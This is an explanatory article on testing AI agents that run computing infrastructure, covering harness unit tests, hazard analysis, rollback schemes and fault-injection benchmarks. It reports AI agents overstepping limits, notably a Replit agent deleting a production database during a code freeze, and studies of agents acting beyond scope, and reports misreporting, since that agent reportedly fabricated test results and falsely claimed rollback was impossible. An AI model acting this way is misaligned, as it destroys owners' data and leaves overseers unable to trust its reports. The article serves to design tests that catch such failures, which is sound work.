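# Testing AI agents that operate computing infrastructure: code coverage and end-to-end evaluation

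## What an infrastructure agent is and what a test of one can ask

An infrastructure agent is a language model, together with the program around it, that observes and changes running computer systems. It does part of the job of a site reliability engineer (SRE), who keeps a company's online services running and responds when one goes down. Engineers have used scripts to automate parts of this job for decades, but a script runs the same action whatever the circumstances. An agent examines the system first, so the same symptom can lead it to restart a service one night and add capacity the next. This flexibility makes agents attractive but also awkward to test, because no list of rules shows testers everything an agent might do.

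### One incident, from alert to repair

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent gives a worked example. At 3:47 a.m., an alert fires for high memory use on a production web service. The agent acknowledges the alert and starts reading.

An agent of this kind can usually read three kinds of records. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory use or requests per second. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow a single request from component to component, showing where it slowed down or stopped. In Microsoft's example, the metrics show that memory use has climbed to 94 percent over two hours. The deployment history contains no recent release that might explain the climb. The agent's notes on past incidents include a similar case from January, which a restart resolved. So the agent proposes a restart and posts its evidence with two buttons, Approve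 and Deny. After an engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, checks memory use again, finds it at 42 percent and marks the incident as resolved.

Nobody in this story has found out why memory climbed. A restart clears memory regardless of what filled it, and if the program leaks memory, the climb begins again. The restart is a mitigation, an action that ends or reduces a failure whether or not anyone understands the cause. The diagnosis behind it is based on a resemblance to January, which is weak evidence of a kind that models tend to misread. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic and rates language models as superhuman at going through logs and traces, but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. The final check is also weak, because the agent grades its own repair on one reading of one metric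 shortly after the restart.

### The four parts under test

When an agent restarts a service, the language model only produces text, which includes a request to call the restart tool with the service's name. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, extracts the request, checks it against any limits the developers set, and calls the tool, a function that sends the actual command. The surrounding system (servers, databases, user traffic) responds, and the harness returns the result to the model as more text. This loop may repeat for dozens of steps.

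Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast this loop with traditional software, which is deterministic: the same input gives the same output. An agent that runs twice on the same task may call different tools in a different order and end up somewhere else. It helps to be precise about where the variation comes from:

- The harness is deterministic, near enough. Given the same model output it makes the same call, timers and parallel requests aside.
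- The code of each tool is deterministic as well, although a tool that reads memory use will return a different number a minute later.
- The model, as normally run, is not deterministic, because it picks each next piece of text partly by chance.
- The surrounding system is not deterministic in practice, since traffic and timing never repeat exactly.

Randomness in the model and changes in the system compound each other. A slightly different first guess leads to a different query, which returns different data and alters the steps that follow. Huo and colleagues point out that one flawed early step can affect every later one and become visible only at the end. They therefore want testers to work from the trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, already keeps such a record for its own commercial agent, logging every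 reasoning step and action.

### Kubernetes, and the chain from fault to failure

Many of the services that these agents look after run on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs across many machines and keeps them running. It packs each program into a container, a sealed bundle with everything the program needs, and it makes containers from a stored template called an image. Four more terms are necessary:

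- A cluster is the set of machines that Kubernetes manages as one.
- A pod is the smallest unit that it starts or stops, consisting of one container or a few that belong together.
- A deployment is a standing instruction, for instance "keep three copies of this pod running, from this image". When a pod dies, Kubernetes starts another to restore the count.
- An operator is a program on the cluster that manages one complicated application, often a database, much as a human administrator would. (Some vendors also use the word for the person who supervises the agent. Here it always means the program.)

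*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that deliberately breaks a running system and sets agents to repair it, describes a case that involves all four terms. A database on the cluster has an operator, which runs in its own pod. The testers misspell the name of the operator's image by adding one letter. Kubernetes keeps retrying, with a wait between attempts, but no image with that name exists, so the pod never starts. Restarting the pod would not help because the deployment would still specify the misspelled image, so the agent has to change the deployment.

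The misspelling is a fault, which is an underlying defect. A failure is the loss of service that users notice. Clark and colleagues take this distinction from a classic model in dependability research, which puts a middle stage, the error, between fault and failure. In another of their cases, someone has set the wrong network port for one service of a social-network application (fault), the service stops working properly (error), and users' requests fail (failure). Many faults never cause a failure. For example, users will never notice a scheduling mistake that keeps an internal monitoring pod from starting. A failure can also end while the fault remains, as happened in the 3:47 incident, whatever the fault was. A tester who wants to know whether the agent "fixed it" has to decide beforehand whether that means removing the fault or ending the failure.

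### An agent with six tools

These distinctions are easier to follow with an example. An invented agent looks after the Kubernetes cluster of an online shop. The shop has a checkout service and a database of orders, which are stored on a volume, disk storage that lasts longer than any single pod. The agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| read_metrics | Returns numbers such as memory use or error rate for a chosen period | Nothing to reverse |
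| read_logs | Returns the text that a service has written | Nothing to reverse |
| restart_service | Stops a service's pods and starts fresh ones | The service comes back by itself |
| scale_service | Changes how many pods a service has | Set the old number again |
| roll_back_release | Replaces the current version of a program with the previous one | Release the newer version again |
| delete_volume | Erases a volume and the data on it | No way back |

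The third column shows whether an action can be reversed, and a reversible action can still do harm. One of Microsoft's sample approval requests warns that a restart will cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and calling scale_service with the number zero takes the shop's checkout offline until someone changes the number. An engineer who notices can still restore the service. After delete_volume, the data is gone unless someone kept a copy elsewhere. Engineers routinely delete unused volumes because disks fill up and old volumes cost money, but deleting a volume that is still needed takes the same call with a different volume name.

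### Levels of test

A unit test runs one piece of code by itself, with stand-ins for everything around it. For the shop's agent, a tester might give the harness fixed text in which the model asks to restart the checkout service, and confirm that the harness calls restart_service exactly once, with that service's name. The test uses no model or cluster, takes milliseconds, and should give the same result every time.

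An integration test runs several real parts together. The tester might connect the harness and the real restart_service to a small cluster, with a prepared script still replacing the model, and check whether the pods restart.

In an end-to-end test, every part is real. Huo and colleagues define it as a test of the complete flow, from the user's input through every layer of the system to the final outcome. To test the agent this way, the tester breaks the checkout service on a test cluster and lets the alert fire. The agent, running on its live model, works until it reports that it is finished, and the tester then inspects the cluster. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the line between integration and end-to-end testing blurs when the application is not fully deployed. A test in which a live model reads recorded logs and its repairs are never applied falls between the two, and listing which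 parts were real is more useful than choosing a label.

End-to-end tests come closest to actual use, but their results are the hardest to judge. The unit test had one right answer, whereas in the broken shop a restart and a rollback may both be acceptable, so the tester needs a check that accepts both and still rejects a bad repair. The agent may also have changed things unrelated to the alert, which a check on the checkout service alone would miss.

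### Three questions that test reports run together

A report that an agent "passed its tests" can mean that its code behaves as written, that it solves incidents, or that it avoids causing harm.

An agent's code can work as written and the incident can end, even though the agent has done serious damage. Suppose that the shop's checkout fails because the orders volume is full. The agent calls delete_volume on it, the database restarts on an empty volume, and customers can pay again. The harness read the request correctly, the tool deleted the volume that the model named, and the error rate is back at zero. But the shop has lost the record of every order it ever took. No unit test of the harness would have failed, and an end-to-end test that looked only at the checkout service would have passed.

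An agent can also avoid doing damage without solving the incident, for example by reading metrics for an hour and changing nothing. And it can solve an incident even when its code has a bug. If the developers meant the harness to stop after three restarts but the limit does not work, a run that needs only one restart will not reveal the bug.

A milder version of the database example appears in a demonstration that Microsoft published in early 2026. A web application failed its health check because its SQL database no longer accepted connections from public networks. With a human's approval, the agent switched public access back on and added a firewall rule, and the health check recovered. This was the repair that the demonstration's author wanted. If a company's security team had closed that access deliberately, the same action would have undone a protection, and the health check would still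 have recovered.

Headline scores mostly measure whether agents solve incidents. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the launch post for an agent from the company Cognition, reports 100 percent end-to-end success on SREGym. The figure is the company's own, and the accompanying chart is labelled SREGym-Lite, which suggests a reduced set of problems. To succeed, the agent must both identify the root cause and mitigate the failure. This is a demanding standard, but Clark and colleagues judge a mitigation by whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, so damage counts against an agent only if those checks detect it. Developers' own test suites have a similar focus. In open-source agent projects, only 7 to 8 percent of tests concern security, performance, resilience and similar properties, according to figures that Huo and colleagues cite.

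### Products in use and what they may do unasked

How much the question of harm matters in practice depends on what an agent can do before a person checks its work, which differs a good deal among the products of 2026.

New Relic, a monitoring company, takes one of the more cautious approaches. Its Kubernetes agent, in public preview late in the year, investigates incidents and writes code to fix them, but engineers review and run that code themselves, according to DQ Channels' *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents*.

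AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March. At first it could only investigate and make recommendations. Since 25 August it has also been able to carry out operations that a person explicitly requests, according to AWS's *What's new*. It can read resources by default, but a customer must enable any operation that creates or modifies them. At its re:Invent conference at the end of the year, AWS announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, which is also generally available, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

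Azure SRE Agent can do more without a human. It starts with read access only. Once a customer allows it to make changes, its run mode determines whether it waits for approval (Review) or acts and reports afterwards (Autonomous). Microsoft sets the agent as a whole to Review by default but sets each new incident response plan to Autonomous, even though it recommends Review for production incidents. A team that grants write access and creates a plan without changing this setting therefore gets an agent that acts immediately. Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure and sends emails and chat messages without it.

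Cognition's Devin Oncall, generally available since October, also acts before a person looks at the problem, at least for some customers. Rachleff and colleagues write that at one customer it often repairs medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a code change, before it pages an engineer.

Microsoft blocks every delete and remove command, in either mode, and sends the user to the web portal instead. The AWS agent also refuses to delete resources, even when the customer's permissions allow it and a person has approved, according to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a hands-on account from August. So neither product would carry out the shop agent's delete_volume. Blocking deletion still leaves many other changes possible. Microsoft's list of write commands, which run without approval in Autonomous mode if the agent's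 permissions allow them, includes the one that grants access rights to other accounts.

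## Stating what the agent must not do

A tester can quickly check Microsoft's safety rule blocking delete commands by asking the agent to delete something and seeing whether anything disappears. "The agent must operate safely" is too vague to check this way. Most conditions are harder to write than the block on deletes, because the harm from a call usually depends on the circumstances. Restarting the shop's checkout at 3 a.m. makes a few customers abandon their baskets. Restarting the orders database while it repairs its own files after a crash can do far more damage, even though the two calls differ only in the service's name. The conditions therefore have to specify the circumstances precisely enough that two people reading the record of a run would agree on whether the agent broke one.

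### Sorting the tools

The care a tool needs depends on what stays lost after someone reverses its action and on its blast radius, which is how much of the system one call can affect.

| Tool | What stays lost after a reversal | What one call can affect |
|---|---|---|
| read_metrics, read_logs | Nothing, unless the logs contain customer data that should not reach the model | No running service |
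| restart_service | Requests in progress and anything held only in memory, including clues to the cause | The service and everything that calls it |
| scale_service | Sales missed while too few pods ran | The service, or the whole cluster if the number is too high |
| roll_back_release | Data that the newer version saved in a form the older one cannot read | The program and others that rely on its newer features |
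| delete_volume | The data | Every service that needs the data |

An action can be easy to reverse and still have a large blast radius. For example, a call to scale_service with 500 instead of 5 may use up the cluster's spare capacity, preventing other services' pods from starting.

Blast radius also depends on how engineers build the system. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, found no collateral damage in any run and attributes this to the separation between customers' networks. The shop could similarly give the agent credentials for only one namespace, a named partition of the cluster. If the orders database is in another namespace, no call the agent makes can reach it, even one with a wrong volume name. A tester can confirm this by trying such a call with the agent's credentials, which takes much less work than watching the model behave well a thousand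 times.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Sorting shows which tools deserve attention but not when a call becomes dangerous. To work that out, testers can use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. It starts from the observation that accidents happen even when every component works as designed, because a controller gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances. The analyst first lists the losses the owners refuse to accept (for the shop, losing orders or being unable to take payments) and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who controls what. Here the controller is the agent, and its tool calls are the control actions, meaning the commands it can give. Finally, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe.

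| Kind of unsafe action | restart_service | delete_volume |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The checkout hangs, a restart would clear it, and the agent keeps reading logs | Old log files fill the storage until the database cannot save new orders |
| Given when harmful | The orders database is repairing its files after a crash | The volume holds the only copy of the orders |
| Wrong timing or order | The agent restarts the checkout before saving the logs that would explain the hang | The agent deletes the old volume before the copy to the new one is complete |
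| Wrong duration | The agent restarts the service every few minutes, so it never finishes starting | A cleanup continues past the volumes that it was supposed to remove |

STPA's fourth kind applies only to actions that last, such as holding a valve open. A single delete_volume call has almost no duration, so this kind makes sense only for a series of calls.

The list needs at least one obligation, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. The first row states that obligation, which is easy to forget when discussing what an agent must not do.

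The next step in STPA is to identify why a controller would give an unsafe command. A common reason is that its understanding of the system is wrong. For example, the agent might assume a volume is unused because its name ends in "-old". The harness has to query Kubernetes to check whether the volume is in use, because the model would repeat the same mistake.

### Preconditions and invariants

Each entry in the STPA table can become either a precondition or an invariant. A precondition must be true when the agent makes a particular call, and the harness can refuse the call if it is not. An invariant must hold throughout the run and after it, whichever tools the agent uses.

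| Applies to | Condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| restart_service | The service is not repairing or converting its data | Precondition |
| restart_service | The harness has saved the service's recent logs | Precondition |
| restart_service | The agent has restarted this service fewer than three times in the past hour | Precondition |
| delete_volume | No pod uses the volume or has used it in the past 30 days | Precondition |
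| delete_volume | A backup exists that the agent cannot delete, and an engineer has tried restoring from it | Precondition |
| delete_volume | An engineer has approved the deletion of this exact volume | Precondition |
| All tools | No order disappears from the database | Invariant |
| All tools | No service that was healthy when the alert fired is down for more than 60 seconds | Invariant |
| All tools | The agent's permissions do not grow | Invariant |
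| All tools | If the checkout still fails ten minutes after the alert, the agent has paged an engineer | Invariant |

The shop's owners have to choose the numbers. Some of the conditions will conflict, and someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. For instance, when the disk is full, the harness may be unable to save the logs, and the agent then cannot restart the one service that would free up space.

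The words "that the agent cannot delete" are there because of incidents like the one at PocketOS in 2026. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an agent, reportedly working on a staging environment (a practice copy of the real system), deleted the company's production database together with the volume-level backups.

A precondition can also stop being true between the check and the call. For example, a pod might start using the volume a second after the harness finds it unused. One remedy is to make delete_volume detach the volume immediately and erase it a week later unless someone objects. The operator pays for an extra week of storage but can undo a call to the agent's most dangerous tool during that time.

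### Conditions from two incidents

People analysing hazards on paper find only those they can imagine, so testers should also work through real incidents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Fortune (2025), working from his posts, puts the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin also shared screenshots in which, SFist (2025) reports, the agent had written that it "panicked" and ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". These statements are poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model's explanation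 of its own actions is also generated text.

The freeze, whatever it consisted of, did not block the commands that deleted the data. This suggests another precondition for the shop, which is that the harness must block every call that changes anything while a freeze is on. The tester can switch the freeze on, send the harness a scripted request for each of the four tools that make changes, and confirm that no command goes out. The test needs no model because the rule should work whatever the model writes.

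The events after the deletion add two more conditions. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed this claim at first, although The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes. An engineer who believes the data is gone may stop looking for it or overwrite a copy that could have restored it. The shop's harness should therefore look up the available backups itself and attach the list to any report of lost data. Every test result or action in the agent's final report should also match an entry in the log of tool calls. A program can check this if the report lists them in a fixed format.

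The second case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been down for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, unnamed sources said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee from the same report, who said the engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" and that there had been at least two such outages.

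Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. It says the event interrupted only the cost-reporting tool Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and brought no customer inquiries. It calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal Amazon documents listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

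The press account of the December interruption relies on anonymous sources, and the other account comes from Amazon, which sells the tool. The two disagree more about blame than about events. In its statement, Amazon does not say whether Kiro deleted the environment or how long the interruption lasted, except that it was brief. A role with too many permissions is also what would let an agent carry out a bad decision.

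The shop can draw conditions from both versions. If Amazon is right, the agent's role must allow only the operations on a written list. A tester can check this by attempting forbidden operations with the agent's credentials on a test cluster, and should repeat the check after every change to the role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. If the press account is right, deleting something and recreating it should count as one action, and its harm should include the rebuild time. An agent with six tools cannot delete a whole environment, but it can scale the checkout to zero and back up. The harness should allow this only if engineers have timed a full start of the service and found it within the limit.

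### No worse than before

A condition such as "the checkout stays available" works poorly during an incident because it is usually false before the agent acts. The 60-second invariant above avoids this problem by covering only services that were healthy at the start. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general solution. Its separate agents for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undoing follow a rule called transactional no-regression, which forbids an attempted repair from leaving the system in a worse state than before.

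To compare two states, the rule needs a number. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and severity is infinite when the whole system is down. Each attempt then proceeds as follows:

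1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. If severity is now equal to or lower than at the start, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses them all, and the mitigation agent can try a different plan.

In one example, an agent shuts down a service to install a new image, the image turns out to be bad, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The agent then undoes its changes, which returns severity to 15. The proof that severity never ends up above its starting value is by induction. Reading changes nothing, the agent keeps a change only if severity has not risen, and an undo restores the earlier state. No completed step can raise severity, so no sequence of completed steps can raise it either.

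The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt has a maximum length, and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS can easily enforce the maximum length, and it can make its own agents take turns. But the turn-taking doesn't cover an engineer who edits the same deployment during an attempt, and an undo might erase the engineer's work.

The exact undo is the hardest to guarantee. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected Kubernetes object, such as the settings of a deployment. To undo an attempt, it reapplies the saved objects, most recent first, and Kubernetes changes the cluster to match. This restores the settings of the shop's checkout but not the contents of its database. If a bad version charged 200 customers twice, the undo does not reverse the charges or recall any emails it sent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that state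 inside applications and interactions with the outside world remain a problem. STRATUS is meant to refuse actions it cannot undo, such as deleting a namespace, or to replace them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

Any gap in those rules is serious because the severity formula does not count lost data. If the rules allowed delete_volume in the full-disk incident from the previous section, the alerts would clear, severity would fall, and STRATUS would keep the change. The shop therefore also needs its invariant about orders. The proof also covers only the states between attempts. Chen and colleagues call the path inside an attempt "hidden", but it is hidden only from the other agents, and customers who try to pay while severity is at 30 will still be affected.

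Undoing one step is even harder when later work that must be kept depends on it. *DART* (2026), a study of recovery in agents that call tools, concludes that undoing such a step requires both saved checkpoints and an explicit test of which rollbacks are admissible.

Undoing failed attempts can also help an agent solve more incidents. STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved three when Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing them, and two when it could not retry. They attribute this to failed repairs making the system harder to save. On the 18 problems of another benchmark, ITBench, it solved nine with the undo and nine without. Eight of those could be solved by restarting pods, which cleared the injected faults, so the undo could make little difference. The evidence for a benefit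 is limited to 13 problems and a model from 2024, and all these figures measure repairs, not the damage that the undo prevented.

### When the request leaves the target open

All of this assumes that someone knows what the agent was supposed to change. Operations requests are often vaguer, and Ji and colleagues tested how agents handle them. They wrote 69 families of routine tasks, such as rolling back a release or deleting a pod that keeps crashing. Within each family, the environment and the one correct action stay fixed while the wording varies. The wording has four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two about how far a mistake would spread. This gives 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in all.

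Five combinations of coding agent and model worked through the prompts in isolated containers, with nobody confirming their commands. Light tools such as git were real, while heavy ones such as the Kubernetes command line were simulated. After each run, a program compared the states before and after with a list of objects the agent should change and a list of everything it had to leave untouched. An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task required.

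The agents overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they took an action. The abstract leaves out that restriction, and over all runs the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. Which runs are counted also changes how the agents compare. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 both overstepped in about 56 percent of the runs in which they acted. But Claude Code acted in 48 percent of its runs and OpenCode in 83 percent, so OpenCode overstepped far more often overall.

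Vague descriptions of the target reduced correct behavior the most. When agents acted, the share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 percent with a fully named target to 8.6 percent with the vaguest description. Warnings about the consequences had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would spread through a shared or production system.

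Ji and colleagues credit only one correct action per task, so some of the oversteps may be defensible choices. Their models are also weaker than the best of late 2026, but stronger models still overstep. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on repairs in live applications. Its safety gate fails any repair outside the permitted scope. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change.

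The shop's agent will face the vague kind of request most nights, because an alert that the storage is 98 percent full does not specify a volume to delete. The precondition for delete_volume therefore requires approval of an exact volume. The two lists also suggest a stricter invariant than a set of prohibitions. For each type of incident, the shop writes down what the agent may change, and any other change fails the test. This test will sometimes fail a sensible repair that nobody thought of, and an engineer then has to decide whether to add it to the list of allowed changes.

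## Unit and integration tests of the program around the model

The harness is responsible for enforcing most of the preconditions for the shop's tools. For example, it must refuse a fourth restart, a deletion that nobody approved, and any change during a freeze. Testers can check all of these as described for the freeze, by sending the harness scripted requests and seeing which commands it sends out. Thousands of such tests finish in minutes.

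### What runs without a model

| Part of the harness | What the tester feeds it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing of tool calls | A request to scale the checkout to "lots", one that names no service, one that breaks off halfway | No command goes out, and the model gets an error message that explains the mistake |
| Permission checks | A request to delete the volume orders-data when an engineer has approved orders-old | The harness refuses |
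| Retry limits | Restarts of the checkout at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30 and 61 | The harness refuses only the one at minute 30 |
| Timeouts | A restart_service that never answers | The harness stops waiting and records the outcome as unknown |
| Rollback code | A repair with three changes, the third of which fails | The harness restores the two earlier settings, most recent first |

The retry test would take an hour in real time, so testers give the harness a fake clock that the test can move forward. The rollback code needs more than one test, because a repair can fail at any step and the undo can fail too. A short loop can run the same repair repeatedly, making it fail at a different step each time.

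Timeouts also need more than one test, because a call that gets no answer within 30 seconds may have failed, or it may have worked and only the answer got lost. Some calls are safe to repeat. For example, setting the checkout to five pods twice still gives five pods. Repeating roll_back_release is riskier. If the first call worked, a second call goes back one release too far, or reinstalls the bad release if the tool now counts it as the previous one. To test this, the tester needs a tool that performs the rollback but returns no answer. The harness should then check which version is running before it sends another command. Making the tool take a version number would be safer still, because repeating the call would then change nothing.

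### Stand-ins and recorded responses

That silent tool is a stand-in, test code that replaces something real. The simplest stand-ins return a fixed answer. Others record the calls they receive, so a test can confirm that the agent sent no delete command. A more elaborate one might imitate a small cluster in memory, where a pod that the agent stops disappears from the next listing.

The tests also need a stand-in for the model. Testers can write its responses by hand or record them from a real session and replay them. Recordings include oddities that a person would not think to invent, such as two tool calls in one response or a number in quotation marks. But they go out of date. If a developer changes what read_logs returns, the recorded responses still reply to the old text, and after a model upgrade they still reflect the old model's output.

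Some developers instead call the real model and set its temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of control in fewer than 1 percent of the tests sampled. It also cites research in which outputs varied even at low temperatures. Stand-ins of some kind appeared in 20 to 24 percent of the sampled tests, compared with about 15 percent in an earlier study of traditional software.

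A stand-in also has to behave enough like the real component for the code that depends on it to run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines ten open-source agents and compares two closely. The developers of Kimi Code, a coding agent, built a reusable kit that creates model responses with all the required fields, plays out valid sequences of calls and results, and runs local servers in place of the model provider. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many stand-ins, but its developers built them case by case. Kimi Code's tests reach far more of the code that handles model output than OpenClaw's do. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the kit, although a comparison of two projects cannot rule out other causes.

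*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a similar approach that combines scripted model responses, recorded traces of each run, and automatic checks on those traces. Its case studies report faster diagnosis of faults, but the evaluation is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much developers benefit.

### A guard that passes its tests and permits the wrong deletion

Before delete_volume runs, the harness has to confirm that no pod is using the volume. Suppose a developer writes this part of the guard as follows, where `storage` is the connection to the company that rents the shop its disks:

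```python
def may_delete(volume, storage):
    answer = storage.list_attached_volumes()
    return volume not in answer.items
```

In the unit test, a stand-in for `storage` returns three attached volumes, including orders-data. The guard blocks the deletion of orders-data and allows the deletion of old-logs, which is not on the list. Both results are correct, so the test passes.

The real interface returns at most 100 volumes at a time, with a token that the caller sends back to get the next page. (Kubernetes splits long lists in a similar way when the caller sets a limit.) One night the shop has 130 attached volumes, and orders-data is number 117. The guard reads only the first page, doesn't find orders-data and permits the deletion. The guard also worked in production while the shop had 100 volumes or fewer, so months of use would not have exposed the bug.

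A contract test checks whether the stand-in behaves like the real interface. The tester writes down something that the calling code relies on and runs the same test against both. Several contract tests look reasonable here, but not all of them find the problem:

| Contract test | Stand-in | Real interface |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has a field called "items" that contains volume names | Passes | Passes |
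| After the tester attaches three volumes, the answer contains all three | Passes | Passes |
| After the tester attaches 101 volumes, the answer contains all 101 | Passes | Fails, because it returns only 100 |

Only the test with 101 volumes catches the mismatch. Attaching that many disks takes time and costs money, but if the interface lets the caller choose a page size, the tester can attach three volumes and ask for pages of two. The tester still has to think of testing long lists. Comparing the field names in the two responses takes less foresight, and would reveal that the stand-in's response lacks the real one's token field, provided that the interface includes the field even when there is no further page.

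Contract tests call the real interface, so they are slower than unit tests and need an account where attaching and detaching volumes does no harm. Running them every night alerts developers when the storage company changes its interface.

The developer now has to make the stand-in return its list in pages and make the guard read every page until a response has no next-page token. The guard should block the deletion if any page fails to arrive. If the interface can report on a single volume, the guard should query only that volume instead of the list.

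A property-based test can then search for remaining bugs. The tester states a rule, and a library generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. Here the rule is that the guard refuses to delete any attached volume, whatever the list's length, order or page size. With the corrected stand-in, the old guard would soon fail. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, would then look for the simplest input that still fails, such as two volumes listed one per page, with the volume to be deleted on the second page. With the original stand-in, the old guard would pass however many lists the library generated, because that stand-in never splits a list into pages as the real interface does.

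The tests also need to check that the guard permits the deletion when every precondition holds. Otherwise, a guard that refuses everything would pass.

Generated inputs are also useful for testing the parsing code. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points in harness code that depend directly or indirectly on model output. At 47 percent of them, the code only checks whether a value is present and has the expected form. A library can generate requests with missing fields, wrong types or empty lists, and the test checks that none of them leads to a command.

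### When the tools fail

An infrastructure agent's tools are most likely to fail during the incidents the agent is supposed to handle. For example, a cluster that is short of memory responds slowly, so a call to read_metrics may time out.

| Fault in a tool | Example | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | roll_back_release gives no answer | The agent repeats an action that has already worked |
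| Partial answer | read_logs returns 1,000 of 40,000 lines | The error is in the missing lines, so the service looks healthy |
| Stale data | read_metrics returns memory use from ten minutes ago | The agent restarts a service that has already recovered |
| Rate limit | The cluster refuses further requests for 20 seconds | The agent retries at once and gets more refusals, or gives up |

Partial answers and stale data are particularly hard to handle because they often come without an error message. The harness can label them, and a scripted test can check that it does. When read_logs cuts off its output, the model should receive a notice that the output is incomplete, and every metric should carry the time of its measurement. For rate limits, the test checks that the harness waits as long as the cluster requires. The test should also count retries across the whole run. If the harness tries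 each call three times and the model makes the same call three times, an overloaded cluster receives nine requests.

Scripted tests cannot show whether the model responds sensibly to a warning that its data is ten minutes old. Testing this requires a live model working with tools deliberately made to fail. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject such faults.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) wraps the agent's tools in a function that randomly selects, before each call, whether to let it through, return an error or alter the answer. A fault profile sets which faults occur and how often.

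| Profile | Share of calls with a fault | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow answers, empty answers |
| Medium | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial answers, changed data formats, stale data |
| Heavy | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits, partial answers, changed data formats, cascading failures |

The main experiments used only the medium profile and a baseline without faults. Agents worked through 20 tasks in four domains (scheduling meetings, booking travel, customer support and online shopping), and a program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat. Gupta ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Including the separate tests of single faults,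 there were 1,280 runs.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the tool faults lowered reliability by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so Reflexion's extra review step did not help here. Rewording the requests lowered success from 96.9 to 88.1 percent, about as much as the tool faults did.

Gupta also injected some faults one type at a time. Agents succeeded in 93.75 percent of runs with rate limits alone, 97.5 percent with partial answers, 98.75 percent with timeouts and 96.25 percent with the full mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each condition had only 80 runs, so rate limits differ from the mixture by two runs and from timeouts by four. These differences are too small to rank the faults. Gupta also observed that agents hit by a rate limit tended to abandon the task instead of retrying,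 which is more useful because a tester can look for the same behavior. Stale data appeared only as part of the mixture, so its separate effect is unknown.

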